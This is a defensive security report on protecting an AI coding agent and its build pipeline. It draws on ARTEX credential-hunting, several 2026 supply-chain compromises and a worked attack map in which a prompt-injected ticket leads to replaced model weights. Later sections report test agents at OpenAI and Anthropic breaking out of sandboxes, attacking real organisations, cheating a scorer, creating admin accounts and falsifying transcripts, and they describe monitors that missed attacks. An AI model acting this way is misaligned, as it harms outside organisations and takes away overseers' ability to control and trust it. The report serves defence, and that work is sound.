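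*AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, a GitGuardian article on Help Net Security, reconstructs the sequence. The agent found a secret belonging to an application and used it to sign in to Entra ID, Microsoft's login service, as that application. It then requested data from Azure Key Vault, where companies store passwords and keys. The first requests failed because they used the wrong version of the API. About 28 seconds later, the agent had switched to the right version without human help, and its requests succeeded.

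The article treats the case as part of a campaign built on ARTEX, an open-source program that plans and carries out attacks with several AI agents. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says that Microsoft attributed the five-minute case to agentic software in general, not to ARTEX by name. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) says that attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets and that agents then used the compromised applications. The case is therefore probably linked to ARTEX, though it may have involved another program.

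Infobae points out that five minutes was the time in one case, not an average. Other reported intrusions took longer. The GitGuardian article cites an FBI alert about some attackers who went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. A permission to grant permissions is dangerous because attackers can use it to gain more access. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖”* reports that attackers in one case added a credential to an application and gave the application the global administrator role.

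ARTEX is a security tool that was meant for testing systems with their owners' consent. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that a GitHub user published it on 26 July 2026 and criminals and state-backed groups soon adopted it. The author later withdrew the code, but users had already made more than 12,000 copies. According to Cybersecurity360, Microsoft found that ARTEX repeats familiar attack techniques quickly and continuously but introduces no new ones.

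Attackers have reason to look for AI credentials in particular. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign in which ARTEX agents stole API keys from AI applications exposed to the internet, tested them and used the working ones to pay for more attacks. Amazon learned this because the agents also sent requests containing their own records to its decoy servers. Amazon warns that the agents may not have breached every target in those records. That caution seems right, because an agent's notes about its own success are weak evidence.

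GitGuardian ran a controlled test of the first step by giving an ARTEX agent a simulated repository with nine planted credentials, some in old versions or side branches. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine, and it began searching within 6 to 13 seconds even when nobody had mentioned credentials. It recovered one key that a developer had deleted in the change right after the one that added it. The model then declined to use the keys, so the experiment did not test the later steps. GitGuardian also designed the repository itself, and an agent searching all of GitHub would have far more material to examine.

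The test does show why deleting a leaked key is not enough. Git keeps old versions, and the key works until somebody revokes it, as LiteLLM discovered. GitGuardian found that more than 64% of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in January 2026. A company that revokes keys only during a weekly maintenance window will be too slow to stop an attacker who needs minutes, and probably too slow to stop most human attackers.

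### Drawing the map

To find out how far an attacker could get, a company can draw up four lists for each agent.

1. Everything the agent reads that an outsider can write to. For the invented company, this includes tickets and their attachments, the documentation of outside packages, web pages and error messages from other companies' services.
2. Every credential the agent holds or could read. The engineers should log in to the agent's machine and look, because a settings file or an old script may contain credentials that nobody meant to give it.
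3. Every action that each credential allows. The cloud provider's permission settings are a better source for this than the agent's instructions, which may forbid an action that the credential still permits.
4. Everything that each action opens next, such as another credential, a machine or the right to change a file that some other program will run.

The engineers then repeat the last two steps for each item they added and stop when they find nothing new. They should include actions the agent has never taken, since an attacker may be the first to try them.

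An agent on an engineer's laptop needs a separate map, because it may be able to use everything the engineer can. The 0DIN demonstration began on this kind of machine. If all 40 engineers run the agent on laptops, the company has up to 40 more starting points, some with much broader rights than the server has.

### From a ticket to the weights

The fictional company's engineers apply these steps to the agent on the server, starting with a customer's ticket. They assume the ticket contains a prompt injection that works.

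| An attacker who controls | can reach | because |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket | The agent | The agent reads every new ticket |
| The agent | The ticketing system | Its API key works for all customers' tickets |
| The agent | The repository | It can upload changes to any branch except the main one |
| The agent | The test servers | Its own cloud role can start and stop them |
| The repository | The build system | The build system tests each change before anyone reviews it, which means running its code |
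| The build system | The release role | Every build job can take on this cloud role, even if it only runs tests |
| The release role | The model storage | The role can replace the files there, including the 4 GB model |
| The release role | The training snapshots | The role can read them |
| The release role | The database backups | The role can read them |
| The release role | The production servers, including the agent's | The role installs software on them |

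Ten assets are reachable from the ticket. Most of the permissions made sense when granted, because the agent has to upload changes, the build system has to test them, and the release role has to install software. The mistake is in the sixth row, where a job that only tests a change can use the same role as a job that releases one. The company probably set it up that way because one role was easier to manage than two.

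If the engineers remove the release role from test jobs, an attacker who starts with a ticket can reach only the agent, the ticketing system, the repository, the test servers and the build system. The table compares this change with removing other permissions instead.

| Permission removed | Assets within reach of a ticket | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Nothing |
| The release role's access to the model storage | 9 | It needs another way to install new models |
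| Test jobs' access to the release role | 5 | It has to maintain a second role for tests |
| The agent's permission to change the repository | 3 | The coding agent can no longer deliver code |

The third row is clearly the best value. Removing access to the model storage would not fully protect the weights, because the release role could still install software on the agent's server and replace the model there.

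The number of assets is a crude measure. It goes up if the engineers list each database backup separately, and a test server counts as much as the customer database. The number is useful for comparing two versions of the same map, but the engineers should also mark the assets whose loss would do the most harm and check whether any path still leads to them.

One path runs through an engineer's review. If the engineer approves the agent's change, the build system merges it and runs a release job, which needs the release role. The count of five assumes that the reviewer rejects anything malicious, but a reviewer who reads only the agent's explanation would miss a change like the hidden script in the OpenHands trials. The map should include this path and note that it depends on a person.

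With the original permissions, an attacker could use the ticket to change the model. The injected instruction makes the agent upload a test that contains the attacker's code. The build system runs the test, takes on the release role and replaces the 4 GB file in the model storage. At the next start, the agent's server loads weights that the attacker chose. An overly broad permission in the build system is enough for this attack, so the attacker doesn't need to poison training data or find a flaw in the model file.

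The digest check at load time would stop this if the attacker could only write to the storage. But the release role can also install software on the agent's server. If the approved digest is in a settings file there, the attacker can change the digest to match the new model, or remove the check. The check is reliable only if the release role cannot change the approved digest or the program that enforces it.

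A map that starts with a ticket also misses attackers who start elsewhere. Suppose an engineer once created a permanent key for the release role and left it in a script on GitHub. Somebody who finds the key can install software on the agent's server, take the agent's credentials, and reach all ten assets. Separating the test jobs from the release role would not stop that attacker. The engineers therefore need to revoke the permanent key and repeat the mapping for each credential on their second list, as if it had already leaked.

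## Vetting the packages, extensions and build systems around an agent

An attacker who has no leaked key and can't trick the invented company's agent may still get in through software the company installs. The agent's server runs Python packages written by strangers, the engineers' code editors run extensions, and the build system runs scripts from the repository. All this code has the rights of the account that runs it, so an attacker who changes it gains those rights without touching the model weights.

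An attacker who steals a publishing credential, the secret that a package index accepts from a package's owner, can upload a release under the owner's name. Many machines fetch the newest version automatically, so a malicious update can spread before anyone reviews it. An attacker who alters a build script can make the publisher's own build system release malware or leak its secrets. Four cases from October and November 2026 show how attackers use and combine these methods.

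### The LiteLLM master key

Of the four cases, only LiteLLM's has a full public account of how the attacker got in. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the key LiteLLM published by mistake on 27 May was the master key to the system that ran its AI agents. The key still worked 136 days later, when an attacker used it on 10 October.

The agent system held a GitHub token so that agents could propose code changes. That task needs few permissions, but the token belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every repository. The attacker used it the same day to run build jobs that captured the tokens of two more engineers. On 21 October, the attacker overrode the protection on the main branch and pointed the release process at a lookalike repository, "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm". A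 release normally needed approval from an account tied to one device in LiteLLM's office, but earlier that week the company had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release.

The malicious version was on PyPI for 104 minutes and in the Docker registries, which distribute ready-to-run software images, for up to 154. Help Net Security reports that it searched for cloud credentials, browser logins and the login files of AI coding tools. Several security companies spotted it within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*, and a researcher reported it 21 minutes later. PyPI took another 77 minutes to block it, so most of the exposure came after it had been detected.

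### The altered Claude Code extension

A malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension was available in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor, from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time on 29 October, according to Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that Phorion, a Mac security company, found the package on Open VSX, a public marketplace that Cursor and similar editors rely on.

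The extension sent the attacker details of the computer and its user, along with the names, but not the values, of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or keys. The attacker could tell from the names which machines were worth returning to. The extension also tried to set up permanent remote access, but this failed on most Windows and Mac computers because it required administrator rights. It installed separate startup programs as well, so Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) warns that uninstalling the extension may not be enough.

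How the attackers got in is still unknown. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic told Microsoft its own systems had not been breached, so the likely explanations are the marketplace or a stolen publishing credential. *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (Barbero, 2025) describes an earlier case in which developers accidentally exposed extension publishing tokens in public repositories, but nothing published so far links those leaks to this attack.

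### The 8,093 altered repositories

The attacker in the GitHub campaign started with working credentials for 4,837 accounts. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* reports that the security company StepSecurity traced some of the stolen tokens to the GitHub app of the hosting service Fly.io. The source of the others is unclear.

The attacker first tested each account by proposing a harmless change. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (2026) counts 61,764 repositories that received such a proposal. About one proposal in six went to a repository that belonged to someone other than the account's owner, because the stolen accounts could also write to colleagues' projects.

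Far fewer repositories received the malware. *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026) cites the security company SafeDep, which counted 8,093 over about 40 hours from 10 to 12 November. Another company, Aikido, confirmed that the malware ran in at least 1,806. Help Net Security's figure of "tens of thousands" therefore seems to include the harmless tests. However, SafeDep probably missed some cases because it searched only the main branches of public projects.

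The attacker changed an existing build script in 7,309 repositories, according to *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub*. In 771 others, the attacker put the malware in a script that runs when someone installs the package, so it could also run on an engineer's laptop. The malware stole build secrets, cloud credentials, keys for AI services, and the repository's contents. The attacker usually undid each change within minutes and deleted the record of the job, so the current code can look clean after a theft. The test proposals are easier to find because 92% were still open when Aikido, which discovered the campaign, counted them.

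### Microsoft's agent-framework package

On 17 November, somebody published two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, on PyPI. Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* reports that the first appeared at 20:35 UTC and that by 21:13 the second had replaced it. The attacker could still publish after the first version was removed. PyPI later blocked the second version too.

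Endor Labs says it detected both versions within three minutes of their release. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* names three other security companies that caught them and says none of the three explained how the attacker got the right to publish.

People download the package about 192,500 times a month, or roughly 270 times an hour. At that rate, there would have been about 170 downloads in the 38 minutes before the first version was gone, so the monthly total is a poor measure of how many people it reached.

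Like the malicious LiteLLM release, both versions ran whenever Python started. They copied passwords and keys, including Hugging Face credentials, from files and from up to 300 other running programs. They also requested new identity tokens from cloud services, though StepSecurity cautioned that nobody has confirmed whether any service issued one.

### How a build system gets new credentials

Those token requests are the reason build systems deserve the most attention. A modern build job can sign in to a cloud account without a stored password:

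1. The job asks GitHub for an identity token, which names the repository, the branch and the build script, and which GitHub signs.
2. It sends the token to the cloud provider.
3. The provider checks GitHub's signature and compares the names with a rule that the company wrote in advance.
4. If they match, the provider issues a temporary credential for a cloud role.

This is safer than keeping a password in a settings file, but any code that runs inside the job can follow the same steps. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that such a build system "is itself a credential", so replacing stored passwords and keys is only a partial fix.

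Suppose an attacker's code runs in the invented company's release job at 14:00 and gets a credential that lasts an hour. The engineers notice at 14:20 and replace every stored password. The attacker's credential still works for another 40 minutes, and if the altered script is still in place, the next release job will give the attacker another one-hour credential.

An hour is also long enough for an attacker to make access permanent. The malware in the November GitHub campaign could create long-lived keys for Amazon's cloud and change a role's rules so that any Amazon cloud customer could use it. On Microsoft's cloud, it could add a rule that let jobs in the compromised repository sign in. These changes remain after every password and token has been replaced, so revoking access after an intrusion has to include finding and removing each one. The number of cloud accounts the attacker changed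 this way is unknown.

A build system can also spread an attack to other companies. Phoenix Security describes a self-spreading program called Mini Shai-Hulud that used a build job's identity to obtain publishing tokens for npm, the main index of JavaScript packages. The program then released infected versions of the packages it could reach.

### Trusted publishing and the npm naming flaw

Trusted publishing applies the same sign-in method to package indexes. The owner of a package tells PyPI or npm which repository and build script may release it. At release time, the build job presents an identity token, and the index issues a temporary publishing credential if the details match. Engineers therefore don't need to hold long-lived publishing credentials. GitHub, which owns npm, sped up the rollout of trusted publishing there after an earlier wave of attacks called Shai-Hulud.

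Trusted publishing works well against stolen publishing passwords. In March 2026, an attacker published malicious LiteLLM versions, probably through a maintainer's PyPI account, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*. In *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, Dholakia then introduced trusted publishing, signed Docker images and version labels that nobody can reassign. Another malicious release still came out in October because the attacker had taken control of the build system that PyPI trusted.

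*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, goes too far in saying that trusted publishing prevents a compromised developer account from being used to publish a malicious package. The LiteLLM attacker published one using engineers' compromised GitHub accounts. The post also promotes Mozilla.ai's own alternative to LiteLLM.

npm's version had a further weakness. The security company Bloom found that npm recognised a trusted repository by its name instead of its permanent ID number, as Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, reports. A name can pass to a new owner, as with the abandoned Hugging Face accounts that Unit 42 registered. Someone who acquired the name of a trusted repository could presumably then publish the package without stealing any credential. GitHub fixed the flaw on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported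 it.

Adebayo's account is a contributed article on The Next Web, and its figures come from Bloom, which sells protection against such attacks. The fix is good evidence that the flaw was real, but it is harder to judge how important the flaw was. Bloom counted more than 1,500 vulnerable packages with more than 10 million downloads in total, an average of only about 6,700 each. By comparison, LiteLLM alone has about 23 million downloads a week.

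### Which measures would have worked

The table applies six common measures to the four cases. The company in the GitHub case is one whose own repository the attacker altered. In the other three cases, it is one that would have installed the malicious version without the measure.

| Measure | LiteLLM | Claude Code extension | GitHub campaign | agent-framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions | Yes | Yes, with automatic updates off | No | Yes |
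| Internal mirror | Yes | Yes, if it also supplies extensions | No | Yes |
| One-day delay before updates | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Signature check | No | Probably | No | Unclear |
| Reviewed build changes | Only at LiteLLM, and only if an owner can't skip the review | Unclear | Partly | Unclear |
| Blocked outbound traffic | Stops the theft | Hard to apply on laptops | Partly | Stops the theft |

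Pinning a package means specifying the exact version to install, ideally with its digest, instead of accepting the newest. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that LiteLLM's build system installed a malicious release of Trivy, a security scanner, in March because it always installed the latest release. LiteLLM's official Docker image had pinned packages and was not affected by that attack.

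Pins appear to have protected many users, judging by the October download figures. If LiteLLM's 23 million weekly downloads were spread evenly, about 237,000 would fall in the 104 minutes that the malicious version was on PyPI. People downloaded that version about 49,000 times, so perhaps four in five downloads in that period were of an older one. This is a rough estimate, because downloads vary with the time of day. Docker labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" gave no protection, because the attacker's release had moved them to the malicious image.

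An **internal mirror** is the company's own copy of approved packages, and machines install only from there. It enforces the approved versions even when an engineer forgets to pin a version or an agent tries to install something new. Bloom reports that agents on a developer's computer install two or three packages directly each day. Even at two per working day, the invented company's 40 laptops would install about 1,600 a month, too many to check individually as they arrive.

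Signature checks would not have helped LiteLLM's users because, as LiteLLM admits, its own system "built, signed and published" the malicious version. LiteLLM began signing without a stored key on 15 November, but that would not have stopped the October attack either.

Checking the source would have been more useful. The build records for LiteLLM's Docker image named the lookalike repository, so a check that required the exact name "BerriAI/litellm" would have rejected the image. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* adds that the official source code for that version contained no malware, so comparing the package with the source would also have exposed the attack. An ordinary signature check would probably have worked for the extension, though, because the attacker apparently had no access to Anthropic's systems and so presumably couldn't have signed as Anthropic.

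On 28 July, GitHub began holding suspicious build jobs in public repositories until a collaborator approves them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens* describes Gheist, a campaign that used stolen tokens to plant build scripts. The security company Wiz examined Gheist jobs in public repositories and found that GitHub had held all of them. GitHub did not hold jobs in private repositories, and some of the attacker's jobs finished there.

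It also didn't stop the November malware from running in public repositories. This may be because Gheist added new scripts, whereas the November attacker mostly changed scripts already in use. The November malware also forged the results of automatic tests to get past branch protection, so requiring changes to pass tests is a weaker protection than requiring a person's approval.

**Blocked outbound traffic.** A list of forbidden addresses would have missed much of this traffic. The agent-framework malware sent its data to a public web service, and the LiteLLM malware used an address that looked like LiteLLM's own. In a sample of 200 malicious changes from the GitHub campaign, about a fifth sent data only to the messaging service Telegram. Allowing traffic only to approved addresses would have stopped these transfers, provided none of these destinations were on the approved list.

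Even a strict list of permitted connections has two gaps. The Gheist attacker made the build job print its secrets in its log, then read the log through GitHub, so the secrets never went to an outside server. A release job must also be able to contact the company's cloud provider, and malware in that job can use that connection to change the cloud account's rules without sending anything to the attacker.

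### What a delay costs

Waiting before installing a new release would have protected users in three of the four cases, because the malicious versions disappeared within a day. GitHub's *Git security vulnerabilities announced* mentions that GitHub now waits three days by default before proposing a version update.

Malware can still be discovered if everybody waits to install new releases, because security companies examine them. These companies found the LiteLLM and agent-framework malware within minutes. A delay doesn't help against a patient attacker, though. The Mir2k models on Hugging Face contained a trojan for at least ten days before the account added the command to start it.

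The main drawback is that security fixes also arrive late. LiteLLM warns that attackers with AI agents can use a published fix to work out how to exploit the flaw before users have upgraded. It plans to give organisations fixes for the worst flaws privately before publishing them.

Suppose the software around the invented company's agent gets 20 security fixes a year. If each fix were delayed by three days and the delays didn't overlap, the company would run software with a publicly known flaw for 60 days a year. If urgent fixes took four hours instead, the total would be 80 hours, or just over three days.

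Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, recommends a short wait for ordinary updates and a faster route for urgent, verified security fixes. Verification matters because an attacker can call a malicious release a security fix. Before using the faster route, an engineer should find a description of the flaw from a source other than the release and compare the new package with the old one. This may take an hour for a small fix, which is practical for 20 fixes a year but not for every update.

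### The invented company's agent

After mapping what their coding agent could reach, the engineers removed the release role from test jobs. They are now reviewing all the software that runs alongside the agent.

| Part | What they find | What they change |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's server | 180 Python packages, 12 of them pinned | They pin all 180, with digests |
| Packages the agent chooses | It can install anything from the public index | It can use only the mirror and has to ask an engineer for anything else |
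| Editors on 40 laptops | Extensions update automatically | Updates wait three days, and engineers install only approved versions |
| Build scripts | Anyone who can upload a branch can change them, including the agent | Two engineers must approve a change to the main branch, each with a physical security key |
| The release role | It accepts identity tokens from any branch | It accepts only the release script on the main branch, and checks the repository's permanent ID if the provider allows it |
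| Build jobs | They can connect to any address and reuse the same machine | They can reach only listed addresses, and the company deletes each machine after the job |

The mirror would have kept the company on the older versions of LiteLLM and agent-framework. The waiting period for extensions would have covered the 11 hours in October. Neither measure would have protected the company from the GitHub campaign.

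Suppose the November attacker has one engineer's token and uploads an altered test script on a new branch. The build system runs tests before anyone reviews the branch, so the approval rule doesn't stop the script from running. The damage is limited because the test job has no passwords and can't use the release role, but the attacker can still read the source code with the stolen token.

The attacker would have to change the main branch to reach the release role, and changing that branch requires two physical keys. An owner of the company's GitHub organisation could switch off that requirement, as the LiteLLM attacker did with branch protection. The company should therefore have very few organisation owners and never give an owner's token to an agent.

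The invented company should also send an alert whenever someone changes these rules. LiteLLM's attacker began overriding branch protection 91 minutes before the malicious release, which would have been enough time to stop it. But that was shortly after 3 a.m. in California, so any rule change should also block new releases until an engineer has looked at it.

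## Limiting what an agent can do, and recovering after a compromise

Pinned packages and a strict build system make it less likely that the invented company's agent will run malicious code, but they can't rule it out, and the agent may still follow instructions in a malicious ticket. The company therefore has to limit the damage the agent could do and plan how its engineers would clean up after a compromise.

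The table lists six limits in rough order of effect, based on judgement rather than measurement. Nobody can misuse a right that the agent doesn't have, whereas human approval works only as long as somebody reads the requests.

| Limit | For the invented company's agent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Its own identity | Separate accounts in the repository, the ticketing system and the cloud | More accounts to create, review and close |
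| Narrow rights | It can upload branches and restart test servers, and little else | Somebody has to adjust the rights whenever the agent's job changes |
| Short-lived credentials | Each lasts an hour | The agent soon stops if the service that issues them fails |
| Isolated execution | It runs commands in a virtual machine that the company deletes after each task | Tasks start more slowly, and failures are harder to investigate |
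| Allow-list for outbound traffic | It can reach six addresses | Some legitimate tasks fail until somebody adds an address |
| Human approval | An engineer confirms four kinds of action | Engineers' time, and requests that nobody reads |

### Separate identities and narrow rights

If several agents share an account, nobody can tell from the logs which one took an action, or block one without blocking them all. In 2026, many of OpenAI's test agents shared one credential for the internal service that supplied their software packages. OpenAI reports that the agents used it to leave one another messages, which nobody had intended, and that some later used it to gain administrator access.

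Giving one agent its own identity takes little work. But if each of the invented company's 40 engineers also runs an agent on their laptop, the company has 41 agents, and giving each one an account in three systems requires 123 accounts. The company should create and delete these automatically, because a forgotten agent account is as useful to a thief as a former engineer's account.

The map of what the agent can reach shows which rights to remove, and the remaining rights can be limited in time. One change described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) was to reduce the number of people and programs with standing (always-on) access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. The invented company could let its agent write to a repository only while the agent has an open ticket for it. This will sometimes block a legitimate task, and a busy engineer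 will be tempted to respond by granting broad, permanent access.

### How long a credential should last

A key valid for 30 days gives a thief 720 times as long as a key valid for one hour. The difference matters most when the thief finds the key late. If the thief finds it in an old log a day after the agent received it, a one-hour key has expired, while a 30-day key still works for another 29 days.

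Giving a key a short life helps much less against a thief who is ready to use it at once. The ARTEX-linked intrusion took five minutes, well within the life of a one-hour key. Cutting the key's life to five minutes wouldn't solve this, because an attacker who controls the agent's server can request a new key whenever the agent can. The agent would also need 288 keys a day instead of 24, and a five-minute fault in the issuing service would stop it. An hour seems a reasonable compromise, and Eric Paulsen of Coder recommended the same limit for build systems to Help Net Security. The agent's permissions determine what a thief can take in the first five minutes.

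### Isolated machines and permitted addresses

Running an agent in a container or virtual machine isolates its commands from the rest of the company's systems. A container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine it runs on, while a virtual machine has its own, so an attacker usually has to find a rarer kind of flaw to escape a virtual machine. Virtual machines use more memory and take longer to start, but the stronger isolation is worth it for an agent that reads text from strangers.

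The invented company's agent needs to reach the ticketing system, the repository, the package mirror, the cloud provider, the service that issues its credentials and the server that collects its logs. With only those six addresses on the list, the agent can't look up documentation on the web, so engineers have to save copies of the pages it needs.

Each service an agent is allowed to use becomes part of the barrier that contains it. OpenAI's package service was an internal mirror, like the one the invented company set up to keep out malicious packages. Agents without direct internet access got out through previously unknown flaws in it. A mirror is a weak point because it has to fetch packages from the internet itself. The invented company could split its mirror between two machines, one that downloads packages and that the agent can't contact, and another that serves the agent and has no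 internet access. OpenAI eventually removed the package service from that research environment.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, with some of their safeguards switched off. Agents in the test reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and copied four private code repositories. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

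The incident matters to the invented company because it downloaded its base model from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. A customer who recorded digests before July can check whether those files have changed by downloading the same revision again and comparing the digests.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents sooner. A monitoring tool flagged the test on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator access to the package service. It rebuilt the service, then resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet the next day. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as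 a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data. It did not find evidence that its agents might be responsible until 20 July.

The agents were more likely to misbehave when they were stuck. The test's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to probe their surroundings. The invented company can easily act on this by setting a time limit for each ticket and telling the agent to hand the ticket to an engineer when it gets stuck.

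OpenAI has since restricted outbound traffic to approved destinations, required high-risk work to run in virtual machines, and put two independent network barriers around that work. It also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. This result is preliminary, and METR estimates that the July tests involved tens of thousands of agents, so even a hundredfold reduction might leave a few that attacked.

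The new monitoring reads the agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff who can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes are expected to pause the work. OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. Even if this claim is right, a response that can take an hour is too slow to stop a five-minute intrusion, so the most dangerous actions need to be blocked automatically.

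### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. Another model published a malicious package, which was online for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems.

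The cause was a misconfiguration. A partner company, Irregular, ran the test environment. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. One of Anthropic's models continued its attack after identifying the target as real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified all three by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objects that nothing suggests the company's own systems would have caught the incidents. This objection is hard to dispute, since the review began only after another company's disclosure. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts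 that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It now thinks the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and were willing to do harm to complete a task. But it still believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Isolation is the more useful lesson for a company that uses someone else's model, because the company can do little about the model's recklessness.

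The two laboratories need different remedies. Anthropic would have discovered its open connection in seconds by running a program inside the sandbox that tried to open a forbidden address. The invented company should run this test before every start of its agent, and start the agent only if the connection fails. The test would not have revealed the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package service, so OpenAI added a second barrier that doesn't depend on the first.

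Anthropic now asks its testing partners to check the isolation before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. It also advises them to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. If a claim is false, the model may conclude that the real internet is part of an exercise.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Their warning is about the most advanced models. The invented company's 8-billion-parameter model is much less likely to discover an unknown flaw by itself, although an attacker who took over its server could use a more capable model.

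### Approvals that people read

Microsoft recommends human approval for high-impact actions, and Help Net Security lists running commands and changing permissions among them. But a coding agent runs commands all day. Suppose the invented company's agent takes 200 actions a day, and one action in 10,000 is harmful. An engineer approving every action would see a harmful one about once every 50 working days. At 20 seconds each, the approvals would take about 67 minutes a day, and few people would still be reading them carefully by the second week.

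The company therefore requires approval for only four kinds of action: deleting data, changing permissions, sending a file to a customer, and installing software that isn't on the mirror. If these come up five times a day, reviewing them takes less than two minutes. The request should show the exact action instead of the agent's summary, since an agent under an attacker's control can leave out the important part.

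It is uncertain how quickly people stop reading such requests. The nearest evidence from the laboratories comes from a different task, in which Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic does not report how often this happened. The saved approvals in Claude Code's settings files also show that many developers prefer not to be asked the same question again.

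A second model can check actions that people don't have time to review. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, its reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run from the Hugging Face incident. A similar Anthropic tool would have blocked two of the company's three main incidents. However, Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning, and they would have missed the malicious package because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Fresh copies of the same model were much more likely to recognise the real internet when shown each result without the earlier context. This suggests that a reviewer, human or not, should judge an action before reading the agent's justification.

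### Cutting off an attacker

When the limits fail, responders should first disconnect the affected machines without erasing them, because their disks hold evidence. They should not test the machines by running ordinary programs. The agent-framework malware, for example, started whenever Python did. Help Net Security reports that StepSecurity advised isolating machines before running Python again, then rebuilding them from a clean base.

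The engineers should next revoke the attacker's access, working from a machine that the attacker never reached. OX Security recommends treating every secret that was reachable from an affected machine as stolen. Replacing passwords and keys is only part of the work:

- **Tokens and sessions.** These can keep working after a password change. Some that OpenAI's agents obtained were valid for a year, so waiting for them to expire is not an option.
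- **Trust relationships.** The engineers look for new accounts, new roles and new rules that let another system sign in. OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created.
- **Signing keys.** Anyone who holds the key that signs access tokens can issue new ones indefinitely. On 19 July agents running a different OpenAI model found signing-key material left over from the earlier intrusion and used it to regain administrator access. They didn't need to keep any malware on the machine.

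Hugging Face also began replacing secrets beyond those it knew the agents had taken, according to SecurityBrief UK. This is sensible when the logs are incomplete, but replacing a secret may break a forgotten program that still uses the old one.

### Searching the logs

Inspecting the current files is not enough, because an attacker may have put the originals back. In the second malicious version of agent-framework, the attacker had restored Microsoft's original startup code and moved the malware to a new file. An engineer who checked only the previously infected file would have found nothing wrong.

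An agent's own record is not reliable evidence either. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, for instance by showing a different command from the one they ran. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two may have counted different things, but an organisation shouldn't depend on which is right. The repository, the cloud provider and the network each keep their own records of what the agent did. The organisation should copy these to a system where the agent can't change or delete anything.

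People can't read logs of this size unaided. Hugging Face used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events and to separate real damage from decoys. METR had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Anthropic's first search also relied on agents, and it missed the January incident. AI is useful for finding events worth reading, but its failure to find an incident is weak evidence that none occurred.

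### Choosing a checkpoint

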